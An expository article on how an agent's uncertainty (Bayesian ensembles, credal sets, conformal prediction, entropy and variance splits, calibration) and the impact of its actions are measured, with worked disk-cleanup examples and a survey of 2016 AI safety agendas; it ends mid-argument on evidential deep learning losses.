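# Measuring a model's uncertainty and the impact of an agent's actions

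## What are the two problems, and why are they stated separately?

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on observations and a goal, such as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a robot that cleans offices, or a program that tidies a disk. Agents seldom know everything relevant to their actions, so they have two things to measure. The first is how unsure the agent's model is, where a model is whatever the agent uses to predict what will happen. The second is how much an action could change or damage.

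An agent's uncertainty about an action is a poor guide to the action's impact. The agent can be quite certain that an action will end in disaster, or have no idea how a trivial one will turn out. Three research agendas published in 2016 therefore treated uncertainty and impact as separate concerns, though they probably can't be separated completely.

### The basic concepts

Much of the vocabulary comes from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, introduces it with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is: 10 for walking dry with free hands, 5 for walking dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted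 by its probability given that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o.

Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, so the walker takes the umbrella.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. Suppose the same three outcomes score 8, 4 and 2. Their order has not changed, but leaving the umbrella now gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the choice flips. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action is best, but widening only one gap can. Whoever sets the utilities must therefore get the relative sizes of the gaps right, which is hard to do for a rare disaster.

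The walker makes one choice and gets one result, but most agents act repeatedly, and what they do now changes what they can do later. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a process in which an agent moves among a set of states by choosing from a set of actions. A transition function P gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R returns a number for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards.

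A state here is a full description of the world at one moment. (Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly, for things outside the chooser's control, such as the weather.) The description must be full because the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable.

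A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Given a policy π, every action in every state has a value. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines that value by way of the return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value of action a in state s, written qπ(s, a), is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes a, and follows π from then on. The chapter gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and searching finds more cans than waiting. But searching may drain the battery, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward for that step is −3. The value of searching accounts for the cans, the risk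 of a rescue, and whatever the robot collects afterward. It doesn't account for a carpet the robot scratches on the way, unless the reward function includes such damage.

The probabilities in these formulas can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can answer only the question about the word. The distinction is less clear than this example suggests, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the usual way of drawing it.

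### An old folder

Suppose an agent looking after a shared disk finds an old folder. It can delete the folder, archive it or do nothing. If nobody uses the folder any more, deletion is best, with a utility of 10, because it frees the most space, and archiving scores 7. If somebody still relies on the folder, deletion scores −200 and archiving scores 2, since the owner can recover the files with a little trouble. Doing nothing scores 0 in both cases. The agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to the folder being in use.

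| Action | Folder unused (probability 0.99) | Folder in use (probability 0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −200 | 7.90 |
| Archive | 7 | 2 | 6.95 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of deleting the folder is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−200) = 9.90 − 2.00 = 7.90. The expected utility of archiving it is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 2 = 6.95. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore deletes the folder. If its probability is right, about one in a hundred such deletions destroys something people need.

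Deletion wins by a small margin, which depends on two numbers the agent has to obtain, the probability of use and the size of the loss. Archiving becomes the better choice if the probability rises above 3/205, or about 0.015, with the utilities unchanged, or if the loss rises above 295 with the probability unchanged. An agent will therefore choose wrongly if it uses a probability of 1 percent when the right figure is 2 percent, or a loss of 200 when the right figure is 300. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't show which input was wrong.

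*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, divides the theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. Rival theories generally replace or extend one of these components. The same division makes it possible to state the two measurement problems separately. One is about the agent's model (how far to trust the 0.01), and the other is about consequences (how bad a mistaken deletion would be). Someone can work on either without having settled how to weigh them against each other.

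Both numbers are less simple than they look in the table. The 0.01 might come from a count of ten thousand similar folders, or it might be a default a programmer typed in. The expected utilities are the same in both cases. If the agent has to decide immediately, the difference may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way for a purely probabilistic treatment. But they add that an agent can often refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty. Here the agent can wait while someone checks the access log, which is more useful when the 0.01 is a default.

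The −200 is a loss, which is different from an amount of change. Deletion removes the same files whether or not anybody needs them, so a measure that only counted altered files would give both columns of the table the same number, although the utilities in them differ by 210.

### Four combinations

Small changes to the folder can produce any combination of uncertainty and impact. If it holds temporary files that a program recreates every morning, and the agent has a year of logs showing this, the agent is sure of what deletion will do and the effect is harmless. If the folder instead holds the only copy of a firm's payroll records, and the agent has read them and seen that the last entry is dated today, it is just as sure of the effect, which is now severe. More data would not make this deletion safer, because the agent already knows what would happen.

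An agent is unsure but can do little harm if it has to choose between two icons for the folder without knowing the owner's taste. It may well guess wrong, but nobody will mind much. The agent would also be unsure if the folder were encrypted and unlabelled, on a server unlike anything in its training, but there a mistake could be grave because the server has no backup.

A gauge of uncertainty gives the same low reading for the payroll records as for the temporary files. An agent that is trying to free disk space, and whose only safeguard is to stop when unsure, will stop at the icon but delete the payroll records. A gauge of impact does not measure uncertainty, so it groups the payroll records with the encrypted folder, though the agent should leave the payroll records alone and might do well to ask somebody about the folder.

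In practice, uncertainty and potential harm often rise together. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made this point in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which sorts the uses of machine learning into two groups. The first includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where errors can do people real harm, the training data are often unrepresentative, and the system makes few predictions. The second includes choosing the compression level of streamed video or the top story on a news site, where errors do little harm and developers can draw on huge amounts of data. Varshney also noted that there was no reason in advance to expect sorting the applications by uncertainty to give the same groups as sorting them by harm. The correlation reflects where people have used machine learning, and the payroll folder is a counterexample to it.

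### Three agendas from 2016

Varshney's grouping came from an attempt to define safety in terms general enough to cover machine learning as well as toys and power plants. He took the definition from engineering, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) credits it to Möller and colleagues. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a thesis from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, had already argued for a concept of safety that explicitly includes epistemic uncertainty. In Varshney's version, a harm is an unwanted outcome whose cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost of harm, which one can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, because of missing knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. Safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty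 of harmful events.

Under this definition, an outcome counts as a harm only if the loss it causes is above a threshold. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Varshney gave the example of a wrong film recommendation, which is a nuisance but probably not a safety matter. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that below the threshold, it is enough to keep the average loss low, while above it, a designer must also reduce uncertainty. If a loss of 200 counts as a harm, it is not enough to know that it lowers the expected utility of deletion by only 2.00. Someone must also check whether the 0.01 probability is reliable.

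Varshney used this to criticise the standard way of training a model, which minimises the average loss on a sample of data. The sample may come from a different source than the cases the model will be used on, or it may contain no examples from the region where a rare case falls. The loss is usually an abstract distance between a prediction and the truth, and doesn't account for lives or livelihoods. He asked for methods that address both gaps and borrowed four strategies from engineering: design the hazard out, keep a safety margin, fail safely (for instance by declining to predict and passing the case to a person), and surround the system with procedures such as audits.

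Some decision theorists reject Varshney's distinction between known and unknown probabilities. They hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, so an unknown probability can simply be averaged over. Varshney acknowledged this view but kept the distinction. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* gives him some support by observing that, strictly speaking, the only clear cases of known probability are idealised ones, such as dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Most real decisions involve unknown probabilities, so the disagreement matters often. The observation doesn't settle it, however, because a Bayesian can accept that most probabilities are unknown and still average over them.

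*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) separates the problems on other grounds. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems, and sorts them by where in the design the mistake lies. Two of the five problems it lists correspond to impact and uncertainty.

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. Amodei and colleagues traced harmful side effects to a wrong objective. If a robot's reward depends only on moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, and no amount of learning will prevent this, because the reward does not account for vases. Distribution shift, where an agent meets conditions unlike those of its training, is a different kind of failure, because the objective may be good while the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, a cleaning robot that has found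 harsh chemicals useful on factory floors might use them in an office, or it might try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it meets one.

One way to tell the faults apart is therefore to ask whether the harm would remain if the agent's beliefs were perfect. If a designer rewards the disk agent only for freed space, even a perfectly informed agent will delete a folder that it knows is in use. Suppose another designer gets every utility in the table right, but the agent has moved to an office where one old folder in five is in use. The agent still puts the probability at 0.01, so it deletes. The true expected utility of deleting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−200) = −32, against 6 for archiving. Correct beliefs would have prevented this second accident.

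Amodei and colleagues asked for a different remedy for each problem. They suggested limiting side effects with a general penalty on changing the environment, or a limited budget of impact, so that designers would not have to list in advance everything the system should leave intact, such as a vase. They called these ideas preliminary because little earlier work existed. For distribution shift, they wanted a system that often performs well under new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. A system could do all of this and still cause side effects such as breaking a vase.

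The third agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was concerned with AI far more capable than that of the time. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed eight open problems. One of them, "inductive ambiguity identification", was to build systems that detect when their training data leave the right answer open and that consult the user only when they need to. The paper illustrated this with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but then someone noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. It had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise that it had no example of a Soviet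 tank on a cloudy day and ask the user.

Taylor and colleagues covered impact measures in a separate entry. Their example was a system asked to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but a ban on large effects would not work, because the intended improvement in the family's life is itself a large effect. They therefore asked for a penalty on unnecessary effects that spares the intended ones, which is more demanding than a penalty on all change.

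They regarded ambiguity identification as the same technical challenge as robustness to distribution shift, but they set a higher bar for success. They wanted guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they would not count a solution that worked only because the system was too weak to get around it. They were also concerned that a system's past experience might not show whether people want some new outcome. A disk agent in that position is unsure about the −200 as well as the 0.01.

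## How can a model's uncertainty be expressed as a number?

A single probability, like the disk agent's 0.01, can't show whether it is based on many observations or a guess. To express the difference, an agent needs a richer representation of its uncertainty and a measure that turns that representation into a number.

### Four representations

Most classifiers return one probability distribution over the outcomes, such as 0.99 for "unused" and 0.01 for "in use". One distribution is enough to express aleatoric uncertainty. But an agent that holds only one distribution treats its probabilities as exact, so *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns it an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even though the probabilities may be wrong.

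A Bayesian agent keeps many models and a weight for each. It starts with a prior distribution over the model's parameters w, updates it on the data D to get a posterior, and predicts with the weighted average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The spread of the models around this average represents what the agent doesn't know. If the true process is among the models and the prior gives it some weight, the posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, and the epistemic uncertainty approaches zero. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the posterior is intractable for all but the simplest neural networks.

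The usual substitute for the exact posterior is an ensemble. A designer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and treats the results as samples from the posterior. Training each network takes a lot of compute, so most ensembles have only five to ten members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn that such small samples will miss the less probable models. Even with ideal random draws, a group of models with 5 percent of the posterior probability has a 60 percent chance of being absent from an ensemble of ten. If only that group predicts a disaster, the ensemble will usually fail to predict it.

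A credal set drops the weights. It is a set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. One way to build it is to start from a set of priors and apply Bayes' rule to each, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, explain in presenting a software library for these methods. Suppose each prior for the disk agent is worth two imaginary folders, and its guess t at the share in use can be anything from 0 to 1. After the agent has found k folders in use among n, its probability for the next one is (k + 2t)/(n + 2). This gives the following ranges:

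| Evidence | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in use among 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 |
| 1 in use among 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0294 |
| No folders examined | 0 | 1 |

The observed frequency is 1 percent in both counts, but with an archiving threshold of 0.0146, only the large count is enough to decide whether to archive. This result holds for every prior in the set, but someone had to choose the set. If the priors counted as much as twenty imaginary folders, the ranges would be wider. An ensemble can also serve as a credal set if the agent includes every weighted average of the members' predictions and ignores how many members support each prediction.

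A prediction set is a set of outcomes, rather than distributions, that contains the true outcome with a stated probability. Conformal prediction can construct one for any existing model. Suppose a designer wants sets that contain the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time, and has 99 labelled examples that were not used to train the model. For each example, she computes a score that is high when the outcome fits the model badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For a new input, the prediction set contains every outcome that scores no higher than the cutoff.

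The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets.

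However, conformal prediction guarantees 90 percent coverage only on average across observations, not for each one, a distinction Simeone (2026) draws in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. The disk agent's sets could contain the truth for every ordinary folder and miss it for every payroll folder, and the guarantee would still hold as long as payroll folders made up less than a tenth of the total. The guarantee lapses when the agent moves to an office with different folders, because the new cases no longer come from the same source.

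The choice of representation matters more for some tasks than for others. Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at declining photographs it would probably get wrong, but ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting photographs unlike those in its training data. The leading methods in both tasks included some that use distributions over models and some that use credal sets, which suggests that the quality of the underlying ensemble matters more than the choice between these two representations.

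### Splitting the total

Once an agent has a distribution over models, the most common way to get a number from it uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is 0 bits if one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Let θ be the probabilities given by one of the agent's models. The entropy of the average prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

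H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

total = expected conditional entropy + mutual information

The expected conditional entropy is the average of the models' own entropies. Researchers use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty because, if the agent knew which model was right, only that model's entropy would remain. They measure epistemic uncertainty with mutual information, which is how much the entropy would fall, on average, if the agent learned which model was right.

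If two equally weighted models both give a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one model instead gives 0 and the other gives 1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each model has an entropy of 0, so the uncertainty is all epistemic. An agent that kept only the average could not distinguish two models that agree on 0.5 from two that are certain of opposite outcomes.

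Variance gives a similar split. If Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The two models at 0.5 have a total uncertainty of 0.25, all of it aleatoric, and the models at 0 and 1 have the same total, all of it epistemic. For problems with more than two classes, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, compute both terms for each class and add up each term across the classes. The values for each class are useful when some mistakes are worse than others. On one cancer scan, their ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A doctor could therefore label more examples of those two diseases, while a single overall number would not have shown which classes to choose.

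Variance is also easier to approximate when an ensemble would take too much compute, as with large language models. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, estimate the epistemic term from how strongly one trained model's prediction would respond to small changes in its parameters, assuming that all parameters are equally and independently uncertain. They tested how well the estimates separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates together scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, whose questions have several plausible answers, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the epistemic estimate was close to chance.

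Entropy and variance are two cases of one construction, which is based on scoring rules. A scoring rule is a loss for a probabilistic forecast, and it is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines the three quantities for any proper rule. Total uncertainty is the loss the agent expects if it predicts the average of its models' forecasts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would still expect if it were told the right θ before predicting. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is how much learning θ would reduce the expected loss.

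Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, produces the entropy split. Brier loss, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, produces the variances summed over classes. Zero-one loss counts an error whenever the class with the highest predicted probability is wrong. The table shows how the choice of loss changes the split for two equally weighted models of a yes-or-no outcome. Each cell gives total uncertainty as aleatoric plus epistemic uncertainty.

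| Probabilities from the two models | Log loss, in bits | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 = 0 + 1 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 = 0 + 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.81 = 0.72 + 0.09 | 0.375 = 0.33 + 0.045 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.93 = 0.72 + 0.21 | 0.455 = 0.33 + 0.125 | 0.35 = 0.25 + 0.10 |

Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. By both estimates the event is more likely than not, so learning which model is right would improve the agent's forecast without changing its answer. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore positive under log and Brier loss but zero under zero-one loss. If the first model gave 0.4 instead, the two models would lead to different answers, and learning which is right would have some value under zero-one loss too.

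Hofman and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty measure should suit the task. They show that total uncertainty, computed with the same loss used to score the answers, is best for deciding which cases to decline. In their experiments, mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty was best for choosing which examples to label next, perhaps because this version ignores uncertainty that could not change the predicted class.

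The choice of measure can make little difference in practice. When Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on pictures of clothing and tested whether it could recognise handwritten digits as unfamiliar, mutual information scored 0.895 and variance 0.882, where 1 is perfect. The way the agent approximates its posterior can matter far more. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on 1 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits and measured mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. An ensemble of ten networks gave 0.017, while a Laplace approximation, which takes one trained network and fits a bell curve around its parameters, gave 0.766.

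### Axioms and repairs

Since nobody can observe the true amount of epistemic uncertainty, it is hard to check a measure against the facts. Wimmer and colleagues instead listed properties that any reasonable measure should have. They concern the agent's distribution over θ, which they call Q:

- A0: Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q puts all its weight on one value of θ.
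- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are greatest when Q is uniform, so that every θ is equally probable.
- A3: Spreading Q out around the same mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version it always raises them.
- A4: Moving Q toward even odds without changing its shape never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty, and in the strict version always raises them.
- A5: Moving Q without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

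Wimmer and colleagues argued that mutual information violates A2, A3 and A5. For A2, suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Its uncertainty is then 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic, although one might expect an agent this ignorant to have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. The highest value, 1 bit, occurs when an agent is sure the coin has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which, even though that agent knows something about the coin. They concluded that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

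One can defend mutual information here because it measures how much finding out θ would help the agent predict the coin, and it ranks the two cases correctly. If the agent knows the coin has two identical faces, finding out θ tells it the result of every toss, whereas if any bias is possible, the coin often remains hard to predict even after the agent finds out θ. People also dispute whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance at all, since an agent would hold the same distribution if it knew that someone had drawn the coin from a bag containing every bias in equal numbers.

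A5 is violated, but by less than first reported. Wimmer and colleagues compared a Q uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 with one uniform between 0.45 and 0.85, and reported mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, respectively. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives figures equivalent to 0.039 and 0.043 bits, and direct calculation confirms these.

The claim that mutual information violates A3 seems to be mistaken. Sale, Hofman, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that one of the claimed violations appears to be incorrect, and a short argument shows that mutual information satisfies A3. Spreading Q around the same mean doesn't change the average prediction, so the total entropy stays the same. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading lowers the models' average entropy. Mutual information is the total entropy minus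 this average, so it must rise. The original example compared a Q with a mean of 0.7 to one with a mean of 0.5, which is not a spread around the same mean. Grünefeld and colleagues are among those who still repeat the claim.

Total uncertainty fails the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the average prediction. Alamri and colleagues point out that this is true for every loss in the scoring-rule family, so switching from entropy to variance doesn't help.

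Variance does satisfy A5, since moving a distribution along the scale leaves its variance unchanged. It doesn't satisfy A2, because a uniform Q has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, while an even split between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25. Variance also has a weakness with rare events, which Toure and Stephens (2026) call boundary suppression in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. If the models' average probability for a class is μ, their variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ). For a class with an average of 0.01, the limit is 0.0099, however much the models disagree.

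Toure and Stephens therefore divide each class's variance by twice its average probability. The scores add up to approximately the mutual information, and they don't shrink to zero for rare classes. They tested this with a network that graded diabetic damage in photographs of the retina and passed uncertain cases on. Using the score for the serious grades reduced the risk of missing a serious case by 34.7 percent compared with mutual information, and by 56.2 percent compared with variance.

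This repair again fails to satisfy A5, and the approximation behind it is least accurate for the rarest classes. Suppose that 99 out of a hundred models are certain that the old folder is unused and one is certain that it is in use. The two class scores add up to 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural), but the mutual information is only 0.056 nats. Toure and Stephens provide a check based on the skewness of the predictions, which flags this case as unreliable.

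| Property of the epistemic measure | Mutual information | Variance | Variance divided by twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: zero if one θ is certain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2: greatest for a uniform Q | No | No | No |
| A3: rises as Q spreads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A5: unaffected by a shift of Q | No | Yes | No |

Alamri and colleagues doubt that axioms are the right place to start. They treat each axiom as a restriction on the choice of loss, and prove that among strictly proper losses, only quadratic ones such as squared error can satisfy A5. Whether A5 is desirable then depends on the application. Under log loss, a small spread around a probability of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as the same spread around 0.5. That seems appropriate when an agent's main risk is a rare disaster, but squared error makes more sense when only the size of its forecasting errors matters.

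Other repairs don't use scoring rules. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) measures uncertainty in predictions of a continuous quantity from the smallest regions that hold a given share of the probability. Its measures satisfy a similar list of axioms, but only a weak version of the one on spreading, so spreading the agent's beliefs around the same mean can sometimes lower its total uncertainty.

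A credal set addresses the complaint about ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the coin can include every probability from 0 to 1 in the set, which gives entropies from 0 to 1 bit. If epistemic uncertainty is measured as the gap between the largest and smallest entropy, it is 1 bit, the maximum, instead of 0.28. However, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) reports that this gap fails one of the six axioms for uncertainty measures on credal sets. The volume of the set fails another. The generalised Hartley measure, which extends the logarithm of the number of outcomes still possible, satisfies all six. A credal set also doesn't weight the probabilities it contains, so the agent can't express that some are far more plausible than others.

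Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whichever of these measures is used. Before the agent has any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a fair coin. Mutual information avoids this only because it starts too low, which makes the aleatoric number too high. In one of their experiments, an ensemble trained on 1 percent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all the training data, the figure was 0.05. The photographs were no less noisy, so most of the 0.71 was epistemic uncertainty.

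A larger model, like more data, can lower the aleatoric number. Alamri and colleagues trained very small networks on an artificial problem and found excess uncertainty that remained however much data they added. It disappeared when they made the networks larger. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, which depends on the class of models and the features the designer has chosen.

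### Calibration

Calibration tests a model's probabilities against what happens. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives a distribution q, the outcomes occur with the frequencies in q:

P(Y = y | prediction = q) = q(y), for every outcome y

If an agent is calibrated, one in five of the folders to which it gives a 20 percent chance of being in use will be in use. Calibration is a much weaker property than it sounds, because a model can achieve it without using its input. Simeone gives the general case of a model that always predicts the overall frequency of each outcome. This model makes the same prediction in every case, so the outcome frequencies among the cases with that prediction are the overall frequencies, which match the prediction exactly.

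Suppose one folder in a hundred is in use, and the disk agent gives every folder a 0.01 probability of being in use. The agent is perfectly calibrated, and it correctly predicts that deleting every folder, as it does, has an average utility of 7.90. A second agent reads the access logs and always knows which folders are in use. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it deletes only the unused folders and archives the rest, for an average utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92. A proper scoring rule such as squared error distinguishes the two agents, while calibration doesn't, because the scoring rule also rewards informative forecasts. The average squared error is 0.0099 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

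Measuring calibration is harder than defining it. A model may never give exactly the same probability twice, so there are no groups of identical predictions to check. The usual solution, the expected calibration error, sorts n predictions into bins, for example ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in b − average prediction in b|, where the sum runs over the bins b and n_b is the number of predictions in bin b.

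The measured calibration error depends heavily on how predictions are grouped into bins. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a model gives half its cases a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.9, but the event occurs in 90 percent of the first half and 70 percent of the second. If all the cases fall in one bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.8, so the error is 0. If the two halves fall in separate bins, the error is 0.2.

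Narrow bins inflate the measured calibration error, because each contains few cases and the formula counts chance deviations as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.5, the gap between its prediction and the observed frequency averages 0.12 in a bin of ten cases and about 0.013 in a bin of a thousand. A difference in measured error between two models on a small test set may therefore be due to chance.

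Tiny changes in a model's predictions can also cause large jumps in its measured calibration error. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case has a calibration error of 0 if half the cases are positive. If its predictions change to 0.501 for the positive cases and 0.499 for the negative ones, the model becomes slightly more informative, but its measured error rises to 0.499 if a bin boundary lies at 0.5. The bins are only partly at fault, because the model also goes from perfect to very poor calibration under the strict definition.

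Small calibration errors can also matter a lot when the event is rare. If the disk agent gives every folder a 0.01 probability of being in use and the true rate is 0.02, its expected calibration error is only 0.01. That would normally be considered excellent, but it is enough to make the agent delete folders it should archive. A test on a hundred folders probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because on average it would find two folders in use where the agent expected one.

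## Can a measure of what the model does not know be trusted?

Some designers train a network to output an estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty, and others estimate it from how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Both methods can provably give the wrong number, and an ordinary calibration test may not detect the error.

### Why training does not produce honest reports

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) describe the difficulty in terms of three levels. The first is outcomes, such as whether a folder was in use, which an agent can observe. The second is the probability of an outcome, which the agent can't observe but can estimate from the frequency among similar folders. The third is the agent's uncertainty about that probability, which has no true value to estimate because the right amount depends on what the agent knew beforehand and which models it considers.

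Methods known as evidential deep learning nevertheless train a network to output a distribution Q over the possible probabilities θ, and score Q against single outcomes y. The simplest score averages an ordinary loss ℓ over Q:

L(Q, y) = E[ℓ(θ, y)], with θ drawn from Q

Under squared error or log loss, moving all of Q's weight to its mean never increases the network's loss. Suppose Q is split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.26, while a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The network therefore learns to report no epistemic uncertainty. After a single toss that lands heads, it minimizes its loss by reporting complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

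The usual remedy is to add a penalty for confidence. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a coin that has landed heads in a share f of its tosses, a short calculation with log loss gives the best report, up to a constant factor:

Q(θ) ∝ θ^(f/λ) · (1 − θ)^((1 − f)/λ)

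A Bayesian who started from a uniform prior and saw N tosses would get the same formula, with N in place of 1/λ. The network therefore reports the same uncertainty as a Bayesian who has seen 1/λ tosses, no matter how many tosses it was trained on. If λ is 0.1, it reports the uncertainty that fits ten tosses, even after ten million. The designer could make λ shrink as data accumulate, but as Bengs and colleagues point out, the uncertainty would then be under external control.

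They required that a good loss make the reported uncertainty fall as data accumulate and vanish in the limit. They proved that the averaged loss fails, and that the penalised loss fails if λ is too small or too large, though their proofs may not rule out a range of values in between. In their simulations the reported uncertainty fell with more data, but its size still depended on λ. On a scale from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for a uniform Q, it was 6.53 after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin with λ = 10, and the same after 100 tosses with λ = 0.1.

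Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any loss could do better. They wanted a counterpart to the proper scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, so that an agent with belief Q would minimise its expected loss by reporting Q. If the agent reports R instead, its expected loss is

E[L(R, y)], with θ drawn from Q and then y drawn from θ

Drawing y in these two steps gives each outcome the same chance as drawing it directly from the mean of Q. The expected loss therefore depends only on the mean of the agent's belief.

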